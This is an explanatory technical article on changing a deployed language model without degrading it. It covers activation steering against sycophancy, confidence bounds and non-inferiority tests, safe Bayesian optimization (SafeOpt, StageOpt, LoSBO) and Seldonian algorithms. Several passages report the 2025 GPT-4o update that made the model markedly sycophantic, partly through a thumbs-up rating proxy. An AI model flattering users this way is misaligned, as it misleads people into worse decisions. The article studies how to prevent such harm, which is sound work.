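# Changing a deployed AI model without making it worse: safe exploration and constrained interventions when side effects are only partly observed

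## The problem: improving a model in use when some effects go unseen

Safe exploration is the study of how to search for better settings of a system without trying harmful ones. It matters most obviously for physical machines, where a single bad trial can wreck equipment or hurt somebody. Companies that run AI language models face a related problem when they change a model that people already use, whether to correct a behavior or add a skill. They want good grounds for believing that the changed model is no worse than the one it replaces, but they can measure only part of what a change does.

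Suppose an operator's chat model is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users when it should correct them. The operator plans to reduce this by steering, which shifts the model's internal state while it runs. Before release, the operator can check three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers: MMLU (knowledge questions from 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene). But people use the model to draft resignation letters and to ask whether a rash needs a doctor, and none of the benchmarks covers these uses.

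The *incumbent* is the model now in use. A *candidate* is a changed version that might replace it, and an *intervention* is any deliberate change to a model. A *side effect* is any change, good or bad, in a behaviour the operator didn't mean to change. Here the intended effect is a drop in sycophancy. Lower MMLU accuracy or a new curtness with grieving users would be side effects.

### Steering, editing and ablating

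A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

x′ = x + c·v

Here x is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and c is the steering coefficient, which sets the sign and size of the change. With c = 0 the model is unchanged.

The vector v comes from contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one sycophantic and one not. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer appended and once with the other letter, and recorded the activations at that letter. Then they averaged the differences over all N questions:

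v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Because both answers in a pair respond to the same question, subtracting one from the other cancels most of the question's content, and averaging the differences leaves roughly the direction that separates sycophantic answers from the rest. During use, the researchers added c·v at every position after the user's prompt. When told that a user thinks people should eat only dessert, Llama 2 called it a great idea with c = 2 and explained why such a diet is unhealthy with c = −2. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also uses a negative c to reduce sycophancy, which is what the operator in the example wants.

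The hard part is choosing how negative c should be. Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients degraded the model's text. The same value of c can also have different effects across layers and models, because activations are larger in some than in others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of x, much as a drug dose is given per kilogram of body weight.

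Steering does not change the model's stored parameters (its weights), so an operator can switch it off at once. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) list this reversibility among steering's main advantages in *From Weights to Activations*. They also warn that models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so steering one concept also affects others, and that steering does not by itself guarantee robustness or safety.

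A weight edit is a targeted, lasting change to some of a model's parameters, often to replace a single fact. *Beyond Update Counts* (2026) compares two weight-editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, using paraphrases of the edited fact, where the answer should change, and ten neighbouring prompts, where it should not. Losses on the neighbouring prompts are side effects, which the paper calls "locality damage".

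An ablation either sets one component's output to zero or removes the part of each activation that lies along a chosen direction. Steering shifts activations by the same amount on every input, whereas removing a direction changes each activation only by how much of that direction it contained.

Ordinary updates train the model further, which changes many weights at once and is hard to undo except by restoring a saved copy of the old version.

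### The formal problem

Write θ for a candidate; for steering at a fixed layer, θ is just the number c. Let G(θ) be the gain in the intended behaviour. Let Δₖ(θ) be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on protected measure k, where a protected measure is a score that the operator refuses to lower by more than a set amount. With K protected measures the problem is:

maximise G(θ) subject to Δₖ(θ) ≥ −ε for every k = 1, …, K

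The number ε is the loss budget. If ε = 0.03, the operator will accept a drop of up to three percentage points on each benchmark.

The operator never sees Δₖ(θ), though, only an estimate from a finite set of questions, and an unlucky set can make a damaged model look fine. So the second half of the requirement falls on the procedure for choosing:

P(the procedure accepts a θ with Δₖ(θ) < −ε for some k) ≤ δ

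where δ is the error rate, often 5%. The probability is over the random draw of test data. It is not the probability that a particular accepted model is harmful, which would also depend on how many harmful candidates the operator tends to try.

The deployed model always satisfies the constraint, because its change from itself is zero, so a procedure can always leave it unchanged. Raj includes this option by putting c = 0 in his grid of coefficients. His rule keeps the coefficients whose losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, estimated pessimistically, stay within the allowed limit, then picks the one with the largest behavioural gain.

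Operators cannot derive the list of protected measures or the size of ε from statistics. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a gentler or cheaper treatment could replace the standard one, and they call the allowed loss the non-inferiority margin. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, argue that the margin should be fixed before the trial, ideally by a panel of patients, clinicians and researchers, and should be smaller when the outcome is death. Setting ε after seeing the scores does not constrain an operator, who can simply choose a value that the change already meets.

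### What a confidence bound means

The pessimistic reading is a lower confidence bound. Suppose the operator runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same 1,500 questions. For each question, let D be +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the change in accuracy. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses the same scoring to reduce labelling. When both versions give the same final answer, D is 0 whatever the right answer is, so nobody needs to label that question.

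The lower bound is then

L = D̄ − z·√(Var(D)/n)

with D̄ the observed average, n the number of questions, and z = 1.645 for δ = 5%. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

In an invented example, the candidate gets 45 questions wrong that the incumbent got right, and 30 right that the incumbent got wrong. The observed change is −15/1,500, a drop of 1 percentage point. The standard error is about 0.58 points, so L is about −1.95 points. The candidate passes if the budget is 3 points and fails if it is 1. If the operator repeated the test many times with fresh questions, L would be above the true change only about 5% of the time.

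The candidate meets the 3-point budget because the operator compares the models question by question. If the operator had treated the two accuracies (say 60% and 59%) as results from separate sets of questions, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points and the bound about −3.9, so the candidate would have failed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that the variance of a paired difference shrinks as the two models' scores on individual questions become more correlated. The scores of a lightly steered model should correlate strongly with those of its unsteered version.

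The standard error is easy to underestimate. Questions often come in clusters, such as several about one passage, and a cluster carries less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. An operator who relies on such underestimates will accept harmful candidates more often than δ allows.

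Average accuracy also doesn't show how many individual answers got worse. In the invented example, accuracy fell by 1 point, but 45 of the incumbent's 900 correct answers (5%) became wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies these "negative flips", which can occur even when the average goes up. The 30 newly correct answers don't help a user who relied on one of those 45. An operator who cares about this can make the negative flip rate a separate protected measure.

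### "No significant harm found"

Evaluations of interventions often conclude that the change had no significant effect on general ability. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because the usual significance test assumes the two models are equally good and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence, which a small test may not provide. Suppose that on 50 questions, the changed model gets four wrong that the original got right, and one right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy has dropped by 6 percentage points, yet the standard exact test gives p = 0.375. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that using fewer participants makes an insignificant result more likely without making the two groups any more alike.

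In the original steering experiments, for example, Panickssery and colleagues tested the model on 570 MMLU questions, rewritten to have two options each, and recorded the average probability it gave to the right answer. Subtracting the sycophancy vector, as the operator here wants to do, lowered that average from 0.63 to 0.58. They concluded that steering did not significantly affect MMLU performance, but their table of averages has no uncertainty intervals. A model that gives both options equal probability scores 0.50, so the steered model lost more than a third of its margin over guessing. The drop may have been noise, but the figures don't show that the true loss was below 0.03.

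The test in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) fits the operator's question. It reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the candidate is unacceptably worse unless the lower bound L is above −ε. Scarce data therefore count against the candidate. Cuzick and Sasieni give the example of a treatment that looks 3% worse, with an interval from 15% worse to 9% better. The difference is not significant, but the treatment fails at a margin of 10% because it could be 15% worse.

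Failing this test does not prove harm either, and *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) includes this caution about its own results on model updates. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed code-writing models against a margin of 3 points, or about 16 of 542 tasks. After correction for testing several sizes, the p-value was below 0.001 for the model with 3 billion parameters and 0.051 for those with 1.5 and 7 billion. The 0.051 result is not evidence that compression damaged those two models.

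A candidate can pass a loss budget while being measurably worse. In TARGIT-A, a trial of radiotherapy given during breast-cancer surgery, the new treatment met its margin of 2.5 percentage points at five years, although it led to significantly more local recurrences than the standard treatment (24 against 11).

### Four gaps in what the operator sees

All of this concerns quantities that the operator measures. More questions make the bound tighter, and they do nothing about the gaps below.

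Updating a model can change behaviours that nobody measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. Steering probably also changes many behaviours that go unmeasured. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one behaviour moved roughly 22 to 33 others. Many of these shifts were small (the median was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale), but three benchmarks would have missed most of the shifts, small or large.

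An operator may measure the right behaviour on the wrong prompts. Ong and colleagues point out that a side effect shows up only where the behaviour has a chance to appear, so they used six kinds of prompt, from coding requests to messages from angry customers. The confidence bound has the same limit. Miller treats the test questions as a random sample from a larger unseen population, and the bound holds for that population. If the questions are all short and in English, the bound doesn't apply to long conversations in Portuguese.

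Sometimes the operator measures a proxy for the real outcome. OpenAI had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later judged that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Raj shows a proxy failing in the laboratory. He chose his steering coefficients by multiple-choice scores, where a positive coefficient should mean more hallucination and a negative one less. In free text, an AI judge scored hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and at about 2.08 with steering in either direction. He used only 24 prompts and did not check the judge against human raters, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Still, the mismatch suggests that tuning on multiple-choice scores may not have the intended effect in free text.

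Some harm takes longer to appear than the test lasts. In the TARGIT-A trial, the gap in recurrence had grown to 3.19 points at a median follow-up of 8.6 years, exceeding the margin that the treatment had met at five years. A forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's early explanation that its update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy flattery at first but make a worse decision months later because of it.

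### Copies and live users

Engineers have to test a new setting for a robot arm on the arm itself, so every trial has real consequences. Safe-set algorithms are designed for situations like this. They start from a setting known to be safe and move outward in small steps.

Because a language model is a file, an operator can copy it and test changes on the copy without harming users. If an extreme steering coefficient makes the copy produce nonsense, the operator can delete it. As long as the copy has no access to outside systems, the operator gains nothing by searching cautiously, and only the computing budget limits what they can try.

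Safe exploration starts to matter when the evidence can come only from live use. The operator can replay recorded prompts to a candidate model offline, but the recorded conversations contain users' replies to the incumbent's answers. They don't show how users would have replied to the candidate, or whether they would have come back the next day. OpenAI's process reflects this limit by following offline evaluations and expert testing with a trial on a small number of users. In that trial, the operator has the same concerns as the robot engineer, because every setting tried affects real users.

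In either case, an operator needs to be careful when accepting a candidate. Because models are easy to copy, an operator can test many candidates, which makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If 20 candidates each break the loss budget, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The accepted candidate then serves all users at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week, and fully rolling back the update took around 24 hours.

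Each accepted candidate also becomes the next incumbent. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes the medical version, "biocreep", in which treatment B is acceptably close to A, and C to B, but C may be unacceptably far from A. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each update were allowed a 3-point drop, five updates could all pass and still add up to a 15-point drop. An operator can guard against this by also testing each candidate against a fixed older model.

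## Theory: exploring outward from a setting known to be safe

If the operator has finished the offline tests and must now learn from live users how far to steer, every setting tried has to stay within the loss budget, as does the one finally adopted. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proposed an algorithm for problems of this kind, called SafeOpt. One motivating case was treating spinal cord injuries, where a badly chosen pattern of electrical stimulation can hurt the patient. Engineers soon used SafeOpt to tune the controllers of small drones, as in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

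If one setting is comfortably within the budget, and there is a limit to how fast performance can fall as we move away from it, then nearby settings must be within the budget too. The algorithm tries one of them, and a good result shows that more settings are safe to try.

### How SafeOpt works

The quantity f(c) must stay above a floor. For the operator, f(c) is Δ(c), the change in accuracy at steering coefficient c, and the floor is −ε. A trial at c returns f(c) plus random noise. SafeOpt also needs at least one setting known to be safe before the first trial, because otherwise it couldn't guarantee that the first trial would be safe.

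The algorithm first turns the measurements so far into a prediction for every c, including those nobody has tried. It does this with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. The user picks a kernel k(c, c′), a function that expresses how strongly the values at c and c′ should resemble each other. Usually the kernel is largest when c and c′ coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. After one measurement y₁ at c₁, with noise variance s², the prediction and its variance are

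μ(c) = k(c, c₁)·y₁ / (k(c₁, c₁) + s²)

σ²(c) = k(c, c) − k(c, c₁)² / (k(c₁, c₁) + s²)

Near c₁, the prediction is close to the measured value and the uncertainty σ is small. Far from c₁, the kernel is nearly zero, so the prediction returns to its default of zero and σ to its value before any measurement. With more measurements, the formulas have the same form but use matrices.

Next come a lower and an upper bound at every setting:

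L(c) = μ(c) − b·σ(c)

U(c) = μ(c) + b·σ(c)

The multiplier b sets the width of the bounds. It has to be larger than the 1.645 used for a single comparison, because these bounds must hold for all settings and all rounds at once. SafeOpt also keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so new data can narrow the interval at c but never widen it.

To decide which settings are safe, the algorithm needs a slope limit m, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant: f may not change by more than m per unit of c. A new setting c′ joins the safe set if some c already in the set satisfies

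L(c) − m·|c − c′| ≥ −ε

The setting c′ is safe to try if f(c′) would still be above the floor in the worst case, where f(c) equals its lower bound and f falls as steeply as the limit allows all the way from c to c′.

Most of the safe set is not worth testing, so Sui and colleagues keep only the *expanders* and the *maximisers*. An expander is a safe setting where, if f turned out to be as high as U, some setting now outside the safe set would qualify. A maximiser is a safe setting that could still be the best one, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set. SafeOpt tries whichever of these settings has the widest gap between U and L, updates the Gaussian process, and starts again.

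Sui and colleagues compared the rule of choosing the most uncertain setting with a greedier version that always tried the safe setting with the highest upper bound. On random test functions, the greedier version sometimes got stuck at a local peak because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe region. Trials there would have shown that better settings beyond the edge were safe.

With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt is guaranteed both to keep every trial above the floor and to identify, after a finite number of trials, a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one it could have reached. The number of trials needed grows with the size of the reachable region and at least as fast as the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes at least four times as many.

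The restriction to settings SafeOpt "could have reached" can exclude the best one. If accuracy dips below the floor at c = 1 and recovers at c = 2, SafeOpt stays on the side of the dip where it started, even if c = 2 would be the best setting. Any other algorithm that relied only on these assumptions and refused to risk a violation would have to stay there too.

The proof assumes that the starting point is safe, that the slope of f stays within the limit m, and that the noise averages zero and never exceeds a known size. It also assumes a known limit B on how complex f is relative to the kernel, and this assumption causes the most trouble.

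The original experiment closest to a chat model used film ratings. Sui and colleagues set the safety floor at the average rating in the data and had the algorithms recommend films to users whose ratings the researchers already had. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the floor. The first four from GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that ignores safety, included *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the floor. Across all users, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation.

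### An invented example with a steering coefficient

Take a loss budget of 0.03 and suppose that accuracy changes by at most 0.05 per unit of c. (These numbers are invented, and to keep the signs simple the operator has reversed the steering vector, so that a larger positive c means less sycophancy.) At c = 0 the change in accuracy is exactly zero, so a positive c is safe if

0 − 0.05·c ≥ −0.03

which gives c ≤ 0.6. The operator can try anything up to 0.6 before taking a single measurement.

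The best first trial is at the edge of the safe set, c = 0.6, where the operator knows least. Accuracy there could have moved by up to 0.03 in either direction, compared with 0.015 at c = 0.3. Suppose the lower bound measured at 0.6 is −0.012. That leaves 0.018 of the 0.03 budget. Since accuracy can change by at most 0.05 per unit of c, the safe set can grow by another 0.36, to 0.96. The steps get shorter as losses use up the budget, so if the lower bound at 0.96 is −0.021, the next step is only 0.18 and extends the set to 1.14.

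Noise also shortens the steps. With the standard error from the earlier invented test (0.58 percentage points), a coefficient that showed no loss would still have a lower bound of about −0.0095, and the next step would be 0.41 instead of 0.6. A multiplier large enough to cover many trials would shorten the step further.

### Several constraints and fewer wasted trials

The original SafeOpt maximises the same quantity it protects, but the operator wants to reduce sycophancy while keeping three benchmark scores high enough. StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, fits this problem better. It gives each protected measure its own Gaussian process, floor and slope limit, and a setting is safe only if it is safe on every measure. The most sensitive measure therefore limits the step size. If HellaSwag accuracy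 could change by 0.1 per unit of c and the other two scores by 0.05, the first step would be 0.3 instead of 0.6.

StageOpt also works in two stages. It first expands the safe set without considering how useful the settings are, then stops expanding and searches the set for the most useful one. This helps when safety and usefulness are measured in very different ways. For example, a doctor can ask only whether the stimulation is comfortable in the first stage and leave the slower measurement of its benefit for the second. In simulations, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best settings sooner.

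But expanding in every direction wastes trials. In the steering example, StageOpt would run some of its first-stage trials at negative values of c, which make the model more sycophantic and which the operator would never use. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) avoids this with an add-on called GoOSE. An ordinary optimiser suggests a setting without taking safety into account. If the setting is in the safe set, GoOSE allows the trial. If not, GoOSE runs trials at safe settings that help determine whether the suggestion is safe, until it can either certify the suggestion or rule it out and have the optimiser suggest another. For example, if the optimiser suggests c = 0.9, GoOSE runs trials around 0.6, not at negative values. In the worst case GoOSE needs as many trials as a full exploration, but on simulated functions in one and two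 dimensions it converged faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt.

### Limiting the total loss instead of each loss

SafeOpt counts any trial below the floor as a failure. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is stricter than some problems require. If a robot's crash only spoils one experimental run, a few crashes are acceptable, and allowing them lets the search try riskier settings and end with a better robot.

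Conservative bandits apply a similar idea to repeated choices. In a bandit problem, someone chooses among several options again and again, each with an unknown average reward, and learns only about the option chosen. Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and Szepesvári added a default option in *Conservative Bandits* (2016), and, as Turchetta and colleagues put it, defined safety as a constraint on the cumulative reward. If the default earns r₀ per round on average and α is the permitted shortfall, the expected rewards must satisfy, after every round t,

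r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α)·r₀·t

Suppose the default is the incumbent, which satisfies users 80% of the time (r₀ = 0.8), and α is 5%. The average reward must then stay at or above 0.76, and each incumbent round exceeds that by 0.04. A trial of an unknown candidate might yield nothing, a shortfall of 0.76, so the operator needs 19 incumbent rounds to offset it (19 × 0.04 = 0.76). If earlier evidence shows that the candidate yields at least 0.6, the shortfall is at most 0.16 and four rounds are enough. Once the lower bound on the candidate's reward reaches 0.76, its trials no longer need to be offset.

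In each round, the algorithm picks the most promising option and calculates what the total would be if that option yielded only its lower bound. If that total would break the constraint, the algorithm uses the default instead.

In live traffic, this looks like a small staged release that sends one conversation in twenty to the candidate. But the guarantee averages over people, and nineteen users getting their usual answer does not make up for one getting dangerous medical advice. A small release can also reach many people, since a twentieth of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was about 25 million. A limit on total loss is therefore a poor constraint for rare, severe harms, though a reasonable one for losses that can sensibly be added together, such as slightly more unhelpful answers.

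Safe linear bandits, which Amani and colleagues studied in 2019, again enforce the constraint in every round. They assume much more about the shape of the response, because the constraint must be a linear function of the choice, with unknown coefficients. In the steering example, this means Δ(c) = −a·c for some unknown a. A lower bound of −0.012 at c = 0.6 then implies that a is at most 0.02, so the operator could go straight to c = 1.5, where SafeOpt would allow only 0.96. But if the true response bends downward, c = 1.5 could be far outside the budget.

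Exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward even when every setting tried stays above the floor. Bandit researchers measure this loss as regret, the total reward lost compared with using the best permitted option from the start. Losalka and Scarlett (2024) note in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* that expanding the safe region can itself incur high regret. A setting at the edge of that region can be safe but much worse than one the operator already knows, and users get the worse results during a live trial.

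### The guarantee and the guessed multiplier

SafeOpt's safety guarantee depends on the multiplier b. The 2015 proof uses

b² = 2B + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ)

where t is the round and γ measures how much t trials could reveal about f. Even if we set γ to 1 and ignore B, the first round at δ = 5% gives a b of about 90. Bounds that reach 90 standard deviations in each direction would certify almost nothing.

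Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of replaced the formula for b with a guess, such as 2, 3 or 4. Turchetta and colleagues, for example, set b to 3 in their GoOSE experiments. They also dropped the slope limit, because it is hard to estimate, and relied on the Gaussian process bounds alone. They report that this choice of b is safe in practice, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that such guesses have often worked. But the proof no longer applies when b is a guess, and nobody can tune b beforehand in the situations SafeOpt was designed for, because tuning would require the trials that the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

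To see whether the guess causes actual violations, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random curves of known complexity and simulated 10,000 data sets from each. With b = 2, the true curve left its supposed bounds somewhere in about 27% of the data sets, with large differences between curves. They then ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each curve. Some versions used a newer and much tighter formula for the multiplier:

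b = B + (R/√λ)·√(2·ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here R limits the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process, I is the identity matrix, and K contains the kernel values between all pairs of settings tried so far. The true complexity of the curves was 10, and δ was 1%.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
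| Guess, b = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

A run is unsafe if at least one of its trials falls below the floor. Final performance is the value of the setting the algorithm would recommend, scaled so that the floor is 0% and the curve's maximum is 100%.

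An operator has only one curve and does not know whether it is a bad one, so the average for b = 2 is not a reliable guide to the risk. The formula solves this problem when B is correct. When B is too low, unsafe trials return, and on the worst curve they occur in more than 13% of runs instead of the promised 1%. When B is too high, the bounds in most runs are too wide to certify a first step, so an operator who doesn't know B cannot simply choose a large value to be careful.

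Operators also have no good way to find B, which is an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm grows as the function becomes larger or more jagged than the kernel implies. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that yields a usable limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Most require the exact values of the function that the operator is trying to learn.

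Some researchers are trying to improve the statistical model instead. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) learns the model's settings from data rather than choosing them by hand, and *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives a new error bound for Gaussian noise. The basic approach has not changed much. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as common to model the objective and the constraint with a Gaussian process and to stay where safety is highly probable.

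### Relying on the slope limit alone

LoSBO, the last row of the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' own answer. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing which safe setting to try next, but the process no longer has any say in what is safe. After a measurement y at c, a setting c′ joins the safe set if

y − E − m·|c − c′| ≥ −ε

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true value at c is at least y − E, and between c and c′ it can fall by at most m·|c − c′|. If m and E are correct, no trial can be unsafe, so the guarantee is certain and involves no δ. The operator can also set b to whatever makes the search fastest, since a bad choice costs only time.

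The zero violations in the table are less impressive because Fiedler and colleagues computed the slope limit from the true curve and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function. The experiment shows that LoSBO searches well when the slope limit is right, but not how to find that limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can reason about a slope, for example from physics or a detailed simulation, but cannot interpret the norm in this way.

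The error limit E is also awkward for language models. When accuracy is measured on a random sample of questions, the error has no useful upper limit, because the sample could by chance contain only questions that the candidate gets right. The operator would have to use a limit that holds with high probability, which reintroduces δ.

The number of dimensions is also a problem, because SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a finite grid. With 20 values per coefficient, steering at one layer gives 20 settings, at three layers 8,000, and at six layers 64 million. Fiedler and colleagues consider these algorithms impractical beyond about three dimensions. Their variant, LoS-GP-UCB, needs no grid. Its safe set is a collection of balls around the settings already tried, and it uses ordinary numerical search to look for the best point in each ball. Other researchers have used random projections to handle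 many dimensions, including on a particle accelerator.

Removing the grid saves computation, but exploring a large space still takes many trials. A single slope limit must also hold in the steepest direction. If accuracy is ten times as sensitive to steering at one layer as at the others, every ball shrinks tenfold in all directions, unless the operator knows this and rescales the coefficients. Further training can change billions of weights, so exploring outward one weight at a time isn't feasible. The operator would have to reduce the change to one or two numbers, such as how far to move from the old weights towards the new ones.

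### Does a language model respond smoothly?

Of the theory's assumptions, the existence of a safe starting point holds best for language models. The setting c = 0 is safe by definition, whereas a doctor relies on past experience to judge that a familiar treatment is safe.

The slope limit is much less secure. Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer. Each benchmark question then flips from right to wrong, or back, at some particular value of c, and with 1,500 questions each flip changes accuracy by 1/1,500. If the flips are spread across many values of c, accuracy changes gradually and a modest slope limit is plausible. But if steering breaks something every question depends on, such as the model's habit of answering with a letter, hundreds of questions can flip at nearly the same c. Panickssery and colleagues observed that large coefficients degrade the text, which is a reason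 to expect steeper slopes at larger coefficients.

In a standard network, the probabilities behind the answers change continuously with c, so their slope usually has an upper limit over a limited range. The operator needs to know the value of that limit, which cannot be determined from a few measurements. Two trials give the average slope between two settings, but the steepest slope between them may be far greater.

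In a variant of the invented example, accuracy falls by only 0.01 between c = 0 and c = 0.9, then by another 0.20 between 0.9 and 1.0. From trials up to 0.9, the operator would estimate a slope of about 0.011, well below the assumed limit of 0.05. SafeOpt could certify c = 0.96 as before, but a trial there would lower accuracy by 13 percentage points, when the budget allows only 3. The error rate δ does not protect against this, because it accounts for unlucky data but not for a wrong slope limit. With the correct limit of 2 per unit, the first step would be 0.015, and the operator would need more than 100 trials to reach 0.9 with the same noise as before.

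Estimating a robot's slope limit takes trials that might be unsafe, but an operator can test a copy of the model at coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.02 and look for an abrupt change in its behavior. This removes much of the objection, and most of the need for SafeOpt, for anything that can be measured on a copy.

Some outcomes can be measured only with live users. For these, a scan can still rule out coefficients at which benchmark scores collapse, but it cannot provide the slope limit, because users' reactions may change sharply while benchmark accuracy stays flat.

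Live trials can also violate the other assumptions. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that StageOpt assumes a static environment, which for their patients meant assuming that the response to stimulation did not improve over time. People who use a chat model every day also change their habits, so a coefficient that was safe in the first week may not be safe in the tenth. The noise must also average zero. If users reliably give flattering answers a thumbs-up, the error is in the same direction in every trial, and collecting more ratings only narrows the bounds around the wrong value.

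## Theory: accepting a change only when a statistical test passes

SafeOpt and related methods identify safe new settings from measurements at nearby ones. This requires a limit on slope or complexity that operators rarely know. An operator who can run candidates on a copy of the model can more simply test each candidate directly and release it only if the test shows that its losses are within the budget. This works however abruptly accuracy changes from one coefficient to the next. The main remaining assumption is that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask.

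### Choosing on one part of the data, testing on another

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an early algorithm of this type for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The algorithm tries to replace a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, with a better one. It uses a fifth of the recorded data to pick the most promising candidate and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound is above a floor set by the user, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

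The second part of the data is a holdout, meaning data used only to check the final choice. Without a holdout, the search favours candidates that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 candidates are all exactly as accurate as the incumbent, and the operator measures each with an independent error of 0.58 percentage points, the standard error in the earlier invented test. The highest-scoring candidate will look about 1.1 points better than the incumbent by chance, and that advantage will disappear on fresh questions.

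The search can use any method, because a candidate that truly falls below the floor still has at most a probability δ of passing. But picking the candidate with the highest predicted performance can waste the test on one that is unlikely to pass. Thomas and colleagues therefore also predict whether each policy would pass and favor those that would. For example, strong steering might reduce a model's sycophancy more but change so many answers that the confidence bound is too wide to pass, while mild steering passes.

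*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the same split to decide when to replace a baseline policy. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, its procedure returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended.

The 2015 algorithm protects only the reward it is trying to raise. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), let the user define other harms. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm must satisfy

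P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns. For the operator, g would be −ε − Δₖ(θ), which is positive exactly when the loss on measure k exceeds the budget.

One experiment used nine entrance exams to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. Another experiment adjusted insulin doses in a detailed simulation of diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

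The two algorithms in the insulin experiment were nearly identical apart from the test. An algorithm that only penalises harm can return a harmful policy when it happens to underestimate the harm. The test accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. HC-RLHF later applied the Seldonian design to training language models. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

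### Testing a whole grid of settings

An operator usually wants to compare many steering coefficients instead of staking the holdout on one. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides a general method for this. It treats each setting as a separate suspect: the null hypothesis for coefficient c is that its loss exceeds the budget,

H_c: Δ(c) < −ε

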